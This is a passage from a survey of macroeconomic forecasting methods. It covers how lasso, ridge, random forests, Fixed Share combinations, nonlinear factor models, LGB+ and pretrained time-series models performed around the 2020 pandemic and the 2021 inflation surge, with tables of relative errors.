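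Statistical offices usually publish these two series with GDP or after it. If the models used values from the same quarter, part of their accuracy came from the series' accounting links to GDP, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have matched it. That would inflate the measured accuracy of methods that can pick out individual series, like lasso and ridge, more than that of a model restricted to a few common factors. But it wouldn't fully explain the results, because ridge relied much less on these two series in 2020 and still did well.

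The sample is also too small to support a ranking of methods in a crisis. The four quarters of 2020 account for about three-quarters of the AR's total squared error over the 26 quarters. For lasso, a single quarter produced more than 90% of the squared error in 2020. The thesis reports an average absolute error of 3.2 points and an RMSE of 5.1 for lasso that year, which is possible over four quarters only if one of the errors was about 10 points. Had lasso got that quarter right, its RMSE for 2020 would have been at most 1.5, better than ridge or elastic net.

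## Inflation forecasts before and after the surge of 2021

The rise in inflation that followed the pandemic recession lasted long enough for models to learn from it, so it tests how fast they adapt as well as how far they can extrapolate. It also ended an unusually long period of low and fairly stable US inflation that began in the mid-1980s, during which elaborate models rarely did much better than very simple ones. In 2021, consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93%, about twice what most forecasters had expected.

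### The simple forecasts of the calm decades

In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian found that Phillips curves, which predict inflation from unemployment or other measures of spare capacity, did no better than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. In slides from 2017, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues pointed out that most of the models that had failed to beat such simple forecasts were Phillips curves of some kind, tested before economists had large data sets and machine learning.

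Another simple forecast, which Stock and Watson developed in 2007, treats inflation as a slow-moving trend plus temporary noise. In its basic form, the forecaster updates an estimate $m_t$ of the trend each month:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + g\,(\pi_t - m_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the latest inflation rate and $g$ is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. When the trend hardly moves, a small $g$ works best and other predictors have little left to explain. This fits earlier findings that factors did not improve forecasts of US consumer prices after 1985.

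### The random forest and its re-test

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues challenged this view in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021). They used FRED-MD to forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015 and found that machine-learning models with many predictors were consistently more accurate than the standard benchmarks. The random forest beat every other model, including factor models. But their test covered only years of fairly low inflation.

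Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main results and added many methods, data for Canada and the UK, and US data from January 2016 to October 2022. In this wider comparison, other methods were often more accurate than the random forest. The forest did poorly in 2020–2022, when some boosted trees and a model with changing volatility forecast better. The Canadian and UK results are less informative about the surge, because the *README for data and replication* lists data sets from March 2022, before inflation peaked in either country.

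Studies of other countries mostly found that flexible methods gained ground once inflation left its usual range:

- In Brazil, models rarely beat the central bank's survey of professional forecasters between January 2014 and February 2020, according to *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (2023). From March 2020, most of them beat it by a statistically significant margin.
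- In India, lasso, random forests and boosted trees all did well before the pandemic, but the two tree methods were better than lasso afterwards (*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, 2025).
- In South Africa, Botha, Burger and colleagues (2022), in *Big data forecasting of South African inflation*, found that machine learning could compete with most benchmarks, and did relatively better when inflation was far from its normal level.

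The same global shock hit all three countries, so these results are not independent confirmations. The best flexible method also differs between the studies. In the US tests of *LGB+* (2026), kernel ridge regression did badly before the pandemic but was the strongest machine-learning method after it, particularly for inflation. A forecaster who chose a method by its record up to 2019 would not have chosen it.

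### What the models forecast in January 2021

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asked what a forecaster could have predicted just before the surge. He used the January 2021 vintage of FRED-MD, with data from 1960 to December 2020, and forecast all twelve months of 2021 without updates. The target was the monthly change in consumer prices, expressed as an annual rate.

His benchmark was an ARMA model, which forecasts inflation from its last value and the last forecast error. He compared it with ridge, lasso, the elastic net, a random forest and a neural network with three layers of 400 units. These five models had more than 500 predictors and about 730 months of data to learn from. The predictors were four lags of about 128 series, eight principal components with their lags, and past inflation.

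He also tried two models meant to cope with change. One switches between a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, and the other is an AR whose coefficients can shift from January 2020. Three further forecasts deliberately borrowed from the 1970s. The relative RMSEs below follow from the published monthly forecasts, with the ARMA as the benchmark:

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Relative RMSE over the 12 months |
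|---|---|---|
| ARMA, estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52% | 1.00 |
| Average of the five machine-learning models | 3.00% | 1.14 |
| Regime-switching AR | 3.29% | 1.05 |
| AR with shifting coefficients | 1.73% | 1.38 |
| ARMA, estimated on 1973–1980 only | 6.19% | 0.55 |
| ARMA, more weight on months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% | 0.56 |
| ARMA plus its own forecast errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% | 0.77 |
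| Actual inflation | 6.93% | |

Stevanović reports only the average of the five machine-learning models, so one of them could have forecast well, but the average leaves little room for that. For the random forest and neural network to have averaged 6.93%, the three linear models would have had to average about 0.4%. He found that the machine-learning average was also far too low for five other price indices.

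Professional forecasters missed the surge too. The Blue Chip consensus for inflation in 2021 was 2.0% in January and still only 3.3% in June, when prices were rising at an annual rate of 10%.

The forecast annual average of 6.83% was almost exactly right because large monthly errors happened to cancel out. For October, the forecast was 4.65%, while the actual rate was 11.51%. The ARMA model estimated on 1970s data predicted individual months better, though its annual average was less accurate.

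### How much the 1970s could have helped

The years 1973–1980 made up only 96 of the full sample's 732 months, or 13%, and the other months pulled the ARMA's coefficients towards values typical of a low-inflation economy. In an ARMA with constant $\alpha$ and autoregressive coefficient $\rho$, long-range forecasts approach $\alpha/(1-\rho)$. The full-sample estimates of 0.49 and 0.86 imply a long-run rate of 3.5%. Estimated on 1973–1980 alone, the coefficients are 0.83 and 0.90, and the implied rate is 8.3%. Starting from the same low inflation of December 2020, the full-sample forecast stays near 3.5%, while the 1973–1980 forecast climbs all year.

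Stevanović concludes that the main problem was the composition of the sample, not the form of the model. His results show that a very simple equation could produce a high forecast if its coefficients were estimated on the right years. It is harder to say whether a forecaster could have known which years to use.

The forecast depends heavily on which past period is used. Of the 56 estimation windows Stevanović tried, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The method that adds old forecast errors is more sensitive to this choice, because errors from 1974–75, when a recession brought inflation down, would have led to a forecast of falling prices. The software also made a difference. His main estimate for the 1973–1980 window is 6.19%, but a second program gave 7.69%.

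He also tested the approach on 1979, using only data up to December 1978. Actual inflation averaged 12.45%, while the ordinary ARMA forecast was 8.00%. Adding the errors from 1973 raised the forecast to 12.92%, while re-estimating the model on 1973–1975 raised it to only 9.08%. Weighting months by oil-price growth gave 7.71%, slightly worse than the ordinary forecast, because oil prices weren't rising fast at the end of 1978.

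Inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021. Testing a method only on such years rewards anyone who always predicts high inflation, just as scoring forecasts only in recessions rewards anyone who always predicts a recession. A fair test would also include years when warning signs appeared but inflation stayed low, such as 2010, when US consumer prices rose by only about 1.5% after oil prices had nearly doubled during 2009.

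The table allows a rough estimate of how reliable the warning signs must be for switching to the 1970s estimates to improve forecasts on average. The switch raised the forecast for 2021 by 2.67 points and cut the squared error of the annual average from 11.6 to 0.5. If inflation had matched the ordinary forecast, the switch would have added 7.1 to the squared error. Switching therefore reduces the expected squared error only if a surge follows the warning signs at least 39% of the time, and two successful examples are too few to establish that it does.

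Stevanović argues that signs of the inflation surge were visible by December 2020, citing disrupted supply chains, recovering oil prices and loose monetary policy. One of his indicators is the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure. Forecasters didn't have this index in December 2020, because the bank first published it in January 2022, but they had some of the shipping data behind it. Stevanović says that in May 2021 he made high inflation forecasts based on the 1970s.

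In surveys, he finds a similar effect of experience. In February 2021, the typical American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% for people under 40. The older group already tended to give higher answers before 2020, but the gap widened to nearly two points by mid-2021.

Stevanović also asked two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast inflation in the role of an economist who had worked through the 1970s or one who had started in the mid-2000s. With data up to December 2020, the "experienced" economist forecast 3.87% and the "young" one 2.42%. Both models' training data almost certainly included the actual outcome. Stevanović assumes that this raised both forecasts equally, so the gap between them is unaffected. That may not hold, because a prompt about the oil embargo could also lead a model to draw on later articles that compare 2021 with the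 1970s.

### UK forecasts with adaptive weights

Choosing a historical parallel is one way to prepare for a change. Another is to run several models and shift weight between them as their errors come in. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, tried this for the UK, forecasting monthly consumer price inflation one to 24 months ahead. They combined three forecasts:

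- a univariate model (SARIMA), which is an ARMA that also allows for seasonal patterns and trends;
- boosted trees with 36 macroeconomic and financial series, such as wages, exchange rates and energy prices;
- boosted trees with "microdata", meaning the roughly 90,000 individual prices that the UK statistics office collects each month for its price index.

Products enter and leave the market, so the trees can't use individual prices directly. Chen and colleagues instead summarise each month's price changes in 11 broad categories, such as food and clothing. For each category, they record the share of prices that didn't change, and the average and nine deciles of the nonzero changes. Twelve months of each statistic give 1,452 predictors. They train all three models on only the most recent ten years, and choose each model's settings based on its errors over the last four years.

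The table shows mean absolute errors relative to the univariate model:

| Horizon | Period | Macro series | Microdata | Adaptive combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2015–2019 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| 1 month | 2020–2024 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 6 months | 2015–2019 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | 2020–2024 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 2015–2019 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 2020–2024 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
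| 24 months | 2015–2019 | 1.07 | 1.28 | 0.97 |
| 24 months | 2020–2024 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

At a one-month horizon, the macro model's error was 25% larger than the univariate model's in 2015–2019 and 8% smaller in 2020–2024. The macro model did worse at all 24 horizons in the earlier period and better at 19 of them in the later one. It has more data and also uses trees instead of a linear equation, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Both models became less accurate after 2020. The macro model's average one-month error roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36 percentage points, while the univariate model's nearly tripled, from 0.14 to 0.39.

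All three models missed the rise of 2021–22 at a one-year horizon, so these gains don't mean that the macro model or the microdata model predicted the surge. The largest gains came at horizons of 21 to 24 months, where the univariate model predicted far too much inflation for 2023 and 2024. Data from the surge had led it to forecast persistently high inflation just as inflation was about to fall.

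Chen and colleagues combine the forecasts with an algorithm called Fixed Share, which updates the weight $v_t^k$ of each model $k$ whenever a new error becomes known:

$$v_t^k \propto \left[(1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1}^k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right]\exp(-\eta\,\ell_t^k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of models and $\ell_t^k$ is the absolute error. The exponential term reduces a model's weight after a large error, at a speed set by $\eta = 0.5$. The term in brackets takes 2% of the total weight each month ($\alpha = 0.02$) and shares it out equally, so a model that has done badly for years can regain weight. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one misses by 0.6 points every month and the other by 0.2. The worse model's weight falls to 0.45 after one month and to 0.24 after six.

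The algorithm updates the models' weights late at long horizons, because the error of a two-year-ahead forecast is known only two years later. It continues to share some of the weight equally among the models during those two years, so 38% of the weight in a two-year-ahead forecast is split evenly regardless of the models' past accuracy.

In 2015–2019, the combination was only 1.2% less accurate than the univariate model on average. In 2020–2024, it was more accurate at every horizon, by 16% on average. Most of this gain came from combining the univariate and macro forecasts, which alone gave a 13% gain. Adding the microdata reduced the error by a further 2.9% on average. A single boosted-tree model given all the predictors performed much worse, especially before 2020.

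These results benefit from some hindsight. The algorithm sets the weights using only past errors, but Chen and colleagues used tests on the whole period from 2007 to 2024 to choose which models to include. A forecaster in 2019 might have dropped the macro and microdata models, which had done badly for years.

### Missing history, the wrong model or slow updating

Forecasters may have missed the 2021 inflation surge because their data contained no similar episode, their models had the wrong functional form, or they updated too slowly.

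A lack of similar episodes in the data is a good explanation for the UK forecasts. The data began in 1996, and the highest annual inflation rate before the surge was 5.2%, in 2011, compared with 11.1% in October 2022. The US data included the high inflation of the 1970s, but it had little influence on the forecasts. A random forest trained on data from 1960 onwards could in principle forecast inflation rates like those of the 1970s, but only if the current month's predictors resembled those of that decade. In December 2020 inflation was low, unemployment was 6.7% and interest rates were near zero. These conditions were much more like the years after 2008, so a high forecast was unlikely despite the long history.

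Stevanović's evidence that functional form didn't matter is weaker than he suggests. In his results, adding general flexibility didn't help, since the five machine-learning models together did worse than the ARMA. But his method of weighting months by oil-price growth is itself nonlinear, because it makes the coefficients depend on the state of the oil market. The right kind of nonlinearity might therefore have helped, if a forecaster had known to build it around oil or supply disruptions. It would have been very hard to find from the data alone, with an effective sample of about 33 months. The form of the model also mattered once the surge was under way, since Naghi and colleagues found that some boosted trees outperformed the random forest.

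Slow updating helps to explain the forecasts made later in 2021, but not those made in January, when the data didn't yet show the surge. Stevanović re-estimated his models with each new data vintage until September, and the ARMA's forecasts never rose much above 5%. The machine-learning models reacted to the high readings from May onwards, but kept predicting a quick return to normal.

The trend equation from the start of this section shows why forecasters accept slow updating. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 7% and stays there. With $g = 0.1$, the estimated trend is only 4.3% after six months, while with $g = 0.5$ it is 6.9%. But if the trend is constant and each month adds independent noise, the faster version's RMSE is about 12% larger. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for decades in return for a better forecast in one or two years. A model with changing volatility can avoid part of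 this loss by raising $g$ only when shocks to the trend grow larger, which may be why this kind of model did relatively well in the re-test.

Fast updating can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. The AR with shifting coefficients adjusted to the falling prices of early 2020 and produced the lowest forecast in the table, 1.73%. Even when Stevanović updated the model every month and forecast only one month ahead, its forecasts for 2021 averaged 4.88%.

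The choice of training window involves the same trade-off. A thirty-year window ending in December 2020 contained nothing from the 1970s, while a sample starting in 1960 included that decade but consisted mostly of calm years. By the end of 2024, the 24 months of 2021 and 2022 made up 20% of a ten-year window but only 3% of a sample starting in 1960. The ten-year window gives the surge a lot of influence, perhaps too much, and drops it completely by the end of 2032. The evidence supports keeping the long history but not weighting all of it equally. Where a country's history is too short, other countries' data may help, which is part of the appeal of pretrained models such as BISTRO, discussed later.

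A forecaster could also include a model estimated on the 1970s in an adaptive combination. The model's weight would usually be small, so a false alarm would do little harm to the combined forecast. Neither Stevanović nor Chen and colleagues tried this, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. If the 1970s model had started 2021 with a weight of 10% and the ordinary ARMA with 90%, and Fixed Share had updated the weights each month with the settings used for the UK, the 1970s model would have ended the year with a weight of only about 30%. A faster learning rate would have raised its weight sooner, but would also have made the weights react more to noise in the calm years before.

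## Models that join factors or linear terms to nonlinear methods

An adaptive combination such as Fixed Share keeps its models separate and changes only their weights. Some researchers have joined linear and nonlinear parts more closely, hoping that the linear part will remain reliable when samples are short and that the nonlinear part will help when relationships are not linear. The nonlinearity can enter through the link between factors and series, the coefficients of a regression, one of two forecasts in an average, or the fitting procedure.

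### Curved loadings

In the basic dynamic factor model the loadings are fixed, so a factor value of −4 has twice the effect of a value of −2. Andreini, Izzo and Ricco (2020), in *Deep Dynamic Factor Models*, replace the loadings with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. The inputs are hundreds of macroeconomic and financial series, and the values in the middle layer are the factors. If every layer were linear, the factors would hold the same information as principal components. With nonlinear layers, a series can respond strongly to a factor in a slump and barely at all otherwise. They found that their model improved on a state-of-the-art linear dynamic factor model in simulations and in a real-time test on US data.

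Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, report their results by period, which helps to show when curved loadings are useful. Their equation for series $i$ is

$$y_{it} = g_i(f_t) + v_{it}$$

where $f_t$ holds the factors, $v_{it}$ is noise and $g_i$ is an unknown curve that replaces the loadings. The factors themselves still follow a linear law of motion, with four lags.

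The model puts a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible curves, on each $g_i$. It measures how similar two quarters are by comparing their factors with the same bell-shaped function that kernel ridge regression uses. In one version, two quarters count as similar only if all their factors are close, which lets the factors interact. A simpler version gives each factor its own curve and adds the curves.

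Modeling interactions between factors requires many more weights. To make the calculation feasible, Chernis and colleagues build each curve from a set of fixed waves. With two factors and eight waves per factor, the version with interactions has 64 weights per series, compared with two loadings in a linear model, and the first forecasts use only 108 quarters of data. The prior therefore has to keep most of the weights small. With eight factors, even four waves per factor would mean 65,536 weights per series, while the additive version, which omits interactions, needs 64. The additive version forecast about as well, so interactions between factors don't seem to matter much in these data.

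Chernis and colleagues used 105 series from FRED-QD to forecast US GDP, payroll employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1992 to 2023. Their benchmark was a linear dynamic factor model with four factors and changing volatility. They scored the whole forecast distribution for the four targets together, so their percentages aren't comparable with relative RMSEs.

The best nonlinear model, which had two factors and changing volatility, beat the benchmark by nearly 14% over the whole period when forecasting one quarter ahead. Its advantage was about 9% if the test ended in 2019, and it had no clear advantage if the test ended in 2007, before the financial crisis. For forecasts two years ahead, the gain was about 6% with or without the pandemic.

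Some of this gain may come from using fewer factors. In the test that ended in 2007, a linear model with two factors beat the four-factor benchmark by 4% one quarter ahead and also beat every nonlinear model. The nonlinear models with two factors and changing volatility beat their linear counterpart only at two years ahead, by about 3%.

Forecasts of the federal funds rate improved most, by almost 14% one quarter ahead. When the rate is near zero it can hardly fall further, so a slump that would once have led to large cuts leads to almost none, and a fixed loading can't describe both situations. The GDP forecasts improved by about 7%, which was not statistically significant, and the employment forecasts didn't improve. Unexpectedly, part of the "pandemic" gain for GDP came from the calmer years after the crash. From 2021 to 2023, the nonlinear model gave more probability to growth rates near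 the actual ones, while the linear model's range stayed too wide.

### Trees that set the coefficients

Goulet Coulombe's macroeconomic random forest (2024) keeps a linear equation and uses trees to set its coefficients, like the forests with a linear part in the UK pandemic test. Each tree splits the data into groups, chosen so that a small regression fits well in each, and averaging over many trees gives a set of coefficients for every date.

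Suppose the trees give growth an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 when jobless claims are rising and 0.3 otherwise. After a quarter with growth 2 points below average, the forecast is 1.6 points below average if claims are rising and 0.6 points below if they are not.

The forecaster must still choose the variables in the linear equation before fitting the trees, which Goulet Coulombe calls "a specification gamble" in *LGB+*. In the UK test, the forecasts of housing costs depended heavily on this choice. A forest with only past values of the target in its equation did well, while one with factors in it did very badly. In 2023, Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner reduced the guesswork by using the data to select predictors before passing them to a similar forest. They found that partly linear models improved nowcasts of world trade.

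### A factor model averaged with a neural network

Averaging is the simplest way to combine two approaches, since neither model has to change. *A Neural Network Ensemble Approach for GDP Forecasting* (Longo, Riccaboni and Rungi, 2021) averages the forecasts of a dynamic factor model and a recurrent neural network, which reads the data in date order and retains information from one quarter to the next. Both models used 138 monthly US series. The researchers estimated them on data from 1970 to early 2005, then forecast GDP growth up to the first quarter of 2020 without updating the coefficients.

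Because average growth can drift, they gave the factor model a moving constant:

$$\hat y_t = \alpha_t + \beta' f_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \gamma\,(y_{t-1} - \hat y_{t-1})$$

Each forecast error thus shifts the constant by a fraction $\gamma$, much as surprises moved the trend in the simple inflation forecast.

The weight on the factor model, $F$, depends on its mean squared error (MSE) so far in the test and on that of the network, $N$:

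$$w_F = \frac{1/\text{MSE}_F}{1/\text{MSE}_F + 1/\text{MSE}_N}$$

If the factor model's MSE is 4 and the network's is 2, the factor model's weight is one-third and the network's is two-thirds. Every past quarter counts equally, so the weights soon respond slowly to new errors. Suppose both models have an MSE of 4 after 14 quarters, and in the next quarter a crisis produces errors of 6 points for the factor model and 3 for the network. The factor model's weight falls from 50% to only 41%.

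A later poster by Longo and colleagues gives the results of the published article as RMSEs relative to an AR:

| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, fixed constant | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Factor model, moving constant | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Recurrent network | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
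| Equal-weight average | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The moving constant greatly improved the factor model's forecasts. US growth was slower on average after 2005 than before, so a model with coefficients frozen in early 2005 would keep overpredicting it. Regular re-estimation might have reduced this error without a new equation.

The weighted average clearly beat the network only at one quarter ahead, and that result is a little puzzling. The published ratios for the two models and their equal-weight average imply that the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.86. With errors that similar, the best constant weights would have given a relative RMSE of 0.84, no better than the network alone. The remaining improvement, to 0.81, must come from weights that shifted at the right times, although the rule changes them slowly. The printed formula for the weights includes the error of the quarter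 being forecast, which no forecaster could know in advance. The equal starting weights suggest that the calculation may have used only earlier errors, but if it used the current quarter's error, the reported gain is overstated.

The choice of models more definitely involved hindsight. Longo and colleagues tried two factor models and two kinds of recurrent network, then averaged the pair that had done best in the test period.

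For the financial crisis, they compared accuracy over the first 25 forecasts, which run from 2005 to 2011 and so include several calm quarters. The network and the weighted average were both significantly more accurate than the factor model with the moving constant one quarter ahead, but neither was four quarters ahead. The network's one-quarter advantage over this factor model was not significant over the whole test, which suggests that the network helped mainly around the crisis. When the researchers added data up to early 2021, they found that the machine-learning part also helped capture the rebound that began in the third quarter of 2020.

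### Lines and trees in one fitting loop

LGB+, which Goulet Coulombe introduced in May 2026, doesn't require the forecaster to choose the linear part in advance. It builds on LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, and adds straight lines to the menu. Fitting starts from the average of the target and repeats the following step many times:

1. Draw a random part of the training data and calculate the current forecast's errors on it.
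2. Fit a small tree to those errors.
3. From a random subset of the predictors, pick the one most correlated with the errors and fit a straight line to it.
4. Test both corrections, each scaled down by a learning rate, on the data left out of the draw.
5. Keep the correction with the smaller squared error and discard the other.

For example, suppose unemployment rose by 0.6 points in a quarter when the current forecast was 0.1, an error of 0.5. A line based on jobless claims predicts 0.4 points of that error. With a learning rate of 0.1, adding the line moves the forecast only to 0.14. If the line lowers the mean squared error on the left-out data from 0.250 to 0.241 and the tree lowers it to 0.244, the method adds the line. The next step then fits the errors that remain.

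Because the steps are small, no single line or tree can capture the whole signal. A common alternative is to fit a linear model at full strength and then fit trees to its errors, but the linear model may already have fit part of a curve. In LGB+, the repeated small linear steps approximate a lasso regression. The final forecast is the sum of all the lines and trees, so the forecaster can see how much each part contributed.

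With about 250 observations, the left-out set is small, so the option that does best on it at a given step may do so by chance. A second version, labeled "alternating" in the table below, therefore skips the comparison and adds one line after every block of trees. Blocks of 5 to 20 trees work well.

Goulet Coulombe first tested both versions on artificial data from eight processes, with six predictors, training samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, and signals with 0.5, 1 or 2 times the variance of the noise. The results are averages over ten repetitions. This table shows the share of variance that each method explained in new data, for 250 observations and the noisiest setting, where even a perfect forecast could explain only 0.33:

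| True relationship | Linear regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | LGB+ | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Product plus logarithm | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half linear, half curved | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear terms, sine and square | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Sine plus logarithm | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
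| Smooth peak | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Steps and U-shapes | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Rapid waves | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

LGB+ beat ordinary boosted trees in every row of the table. When the true process was linear, it lost about half as much accuracy as they did, and when the true process was strongly curved, it did not fail as linear regression did. In small, noisy samples from the half-linear process, LGB+ was slightly behind linear regression, at 0.24 against 0.25, although Goulet Coulombe writes that it was the only method to beat linear regression there. LGB+ was ahead, by 0.40 to 0.39, when the signal was as strong as the noise.

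More data helped the purely nonlinear methods catch up in some cases. For the rapid waves in the noisiest setting, the random forest with 1,000 observations explained 19% of the variance, compared with 15% for LGB+.

These simulations test the shape of the relationship but leave out much of what makes macroeconomic forecasting hard. The observations are independent and there are only six predictors, so an ordinary regression has very little estimation error. None of the predictors are near-duplicates.

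### LGB+ before and after the pandemic

The US test used FRED-QD to forecast six quarterly targets one, two and four quarters ahead. The predictors included lags and moving averages of the series, as well as four principal components, so LGB+ could use factors when they helped. The study scored 2007 to 2019 separately from a later period that ends in early 2025. The later period starts in 2022 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, and in 2021 for the other three targets. Because the earlier period contains both the Great Recession and a long expansion, comparing the two periods tests whether a model's success lasts but does not show how its performance differs between calm and crisis.

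The table shows one-quarter-ahead RMSEs relative to an AR with four lags. The factor-augmented regression uses four lags of the target and two lags of each component:

| Target | Period | Factor-augmented regression | Ridge | Boosted trees | LGB+ | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 2007–2019 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Unemployment | 2022–2025 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
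| Industrial production | 2007–2019 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Industrial production | 2022–2025 | 2.56 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| GDP | 2007–2019 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GDP | 2022–2025 | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Consumer prices | 2007–2019 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Consumer prices | 2021–2025 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Housing starts | 2007–2019 | 1.43 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
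| Housing starts | 2021–2025 | 2.42 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The best result was for unemployment before the pandemic, where LGB+'s error was 33% below the AR's. Most of that gain came from the linear terms. New claims for unemployment benefit come before measured unemployment almost by definition, and a single linear term captures such a link much more simply than a tree. Past unemployment entered through both linear terms and trees, which makes sense because unemployment rises quickly in recessions and falls slowly afterwards. For industrial production, the alternating version's error was 12% below the AR's, but its average absolute error was only 3% lower, so most of the gain came from a few very bad quarters.

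LGB+ can also show which past quarters a forecast draws on. For the second quarter of 2009, the alternating version predicted that unemployment would rise by 0.98 points, and it rose by 1.03. The preceding four quarters, from the same slump, had a combined weight of 0.35, mainly through the linear terms. The four quarters from late 1974, during a similar slump, had a combined weight of 0.24, through both the linear terms and the trees.

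After the pandemic, some of the same linear terms made forecasts worse. Production of nondurable materials had usually fallen sharply before recessions, and after the interest-rate rises of 2022 it again pointed to a recession, which didn't come. The alternating version's error for industrial production was 69% larger than the AR's. The version with the contest stayed close to the AR, with an error 0.97 times as large, but it had not beaten the AR before the pandemic.

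Ordinary boosted trees did worse than LGB+ at forecasting unemployment two quarters ahead, with a relative RMSE of 2.91 compared with 1.69, because they forecast an even larger rise. Goulet Coulombe found that only the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Philadelphia Fed, avoided the false recession call. The survey's error for unemployment a year ahead was half the AR's.

Housing starts were an exception, because higher interest rates did slow construction. Building permits, the best predictor before 2020, now made the forecasts worse, while inventories and corporate bond rates improved them. The forecast for September 2022 gave the most weight to the preceding year and to 1981, both periods when interest rates rose steeply. It gave almost no weight to the housing crash of 2007–08, which had a different cause.

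The factor-augmented regression lost much more accuracy than LGB+. It went from 11% better than the AR to 94% worse for unemployment, and from about as accurate as the AR to 156% worse for industrial production. Ridge, which is also linear, did not deteriorate nearly as much for these targets. In the later period, its relative RMSEs one quarter ahead were 1.14 for unemployment and 0.96 for industrial production, and its error for unemployment a year ahead was 41% below the AR's. Linearity alone therefore probably doesn't explain the losses. Ridge spreads small coefficients over all the predictors, whereas the factor-augmented regression doesn't penalize its coefficients and the linear terms in LGB+ concentrate on a few predictors.

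These later results cover only 13 quarters for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, and 17 for the other targets. Goulet Coulombe also warns that the AR did badly for unemployment and industrial production, so the ratios are more useful for ranking the models than for judging their accuracy.

### How much protection combining gives

In its US test, LGB+ had a smaller error than the AR in 8 of 18 combinations of target and horizon before the pandemic, and in 8 of 18 afterwards. Only one combination, housing starts one quarter ahead, showed a gain in both periods, of 3% and 4%. A forecaster who adopted LGB+ where it had beaten the AR up to 2019 would mostly have done no better than the AR afterwards.

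LGB+ gave better protection against very large failures than ordinary boosted trees. In the later period, its worst relative RMSE was 1.69, compared with 2.91 for the trees, and it was more accurate in 14 of the 18 combinations. But before the pandemic it was more accurate in only 7, and its year-ahead forecasts were slightly or clearly worse for all six targets. The linear part helps most at short horizons, where momentum and near-accounting links matter, and can reduce accuracy at longer ones.

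Combining models reduces the risk of a large error only if the models make different mistakes. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.3, averaging them lowers the RMSE by 19%. At 0.86, the correlation implied by the results of Longo and colleagues, the reduction is less than 4%. In 2022 the linear and tree-based models had been trained on the same history, in which steep rate rises usually preceded recessions, so comparing their past accuracy couldn't show that both were about to be wrong. The professional forecasters had other information and could use judgement, so adding their forecasts to an average would be more useful than adding another model trained on FRED-QD.

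This protection can reduce accuracy in short samples. In simulations with 250 observations and a truly linear relationship, choosing LGB+ over a linear regression raised the RMSE by about 4% in the noisiest setting and 8% in the least noisy one. With the same number of observations, the fixed schedule was at least as accurate as the contest between lines and trees for seven of the eight processes at every noise level, and it reduced the 8% increase to about 4%. Many countries have fewer than 120 quarters of consistent data, less than half the smallest sample in the simulations. The contest would be noisier still with so little data, so ridge or a simple average would be a safer starting point.

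## Forecasting models pretrained on other data

Nearly every method so far learns its coefficients from the economy it is meant to forecast, and many countries have only a short history to learn from. A pretrained time-series model learns from other series instead. Its developers train a neural network on a large collection of data, such as electricity use, road traffic, web searches and simulated series, and then fix the weights. To forecast a new series, the user feeds its past values into the network:

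$$(\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+h}) = f_{\hat\theta}(y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

An AR estimates its coefficients from $y_1$ to $y_T$, whereas a pretrained network learns its weights $\hat\theta$ from other data and uses the past values only as input, known as the context. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting because the network isn't trained on the series it forecasts.

To train the network, developers repeatedly take a series, hide everything after some date, have the network forecast the hidden part, and adjust its weights to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the network forecasts a slow drift when the visible part looks like a persistent series and a quick return to the average when it looks like noise. Much of the work of choosing and estimating a model is therefore done during training.

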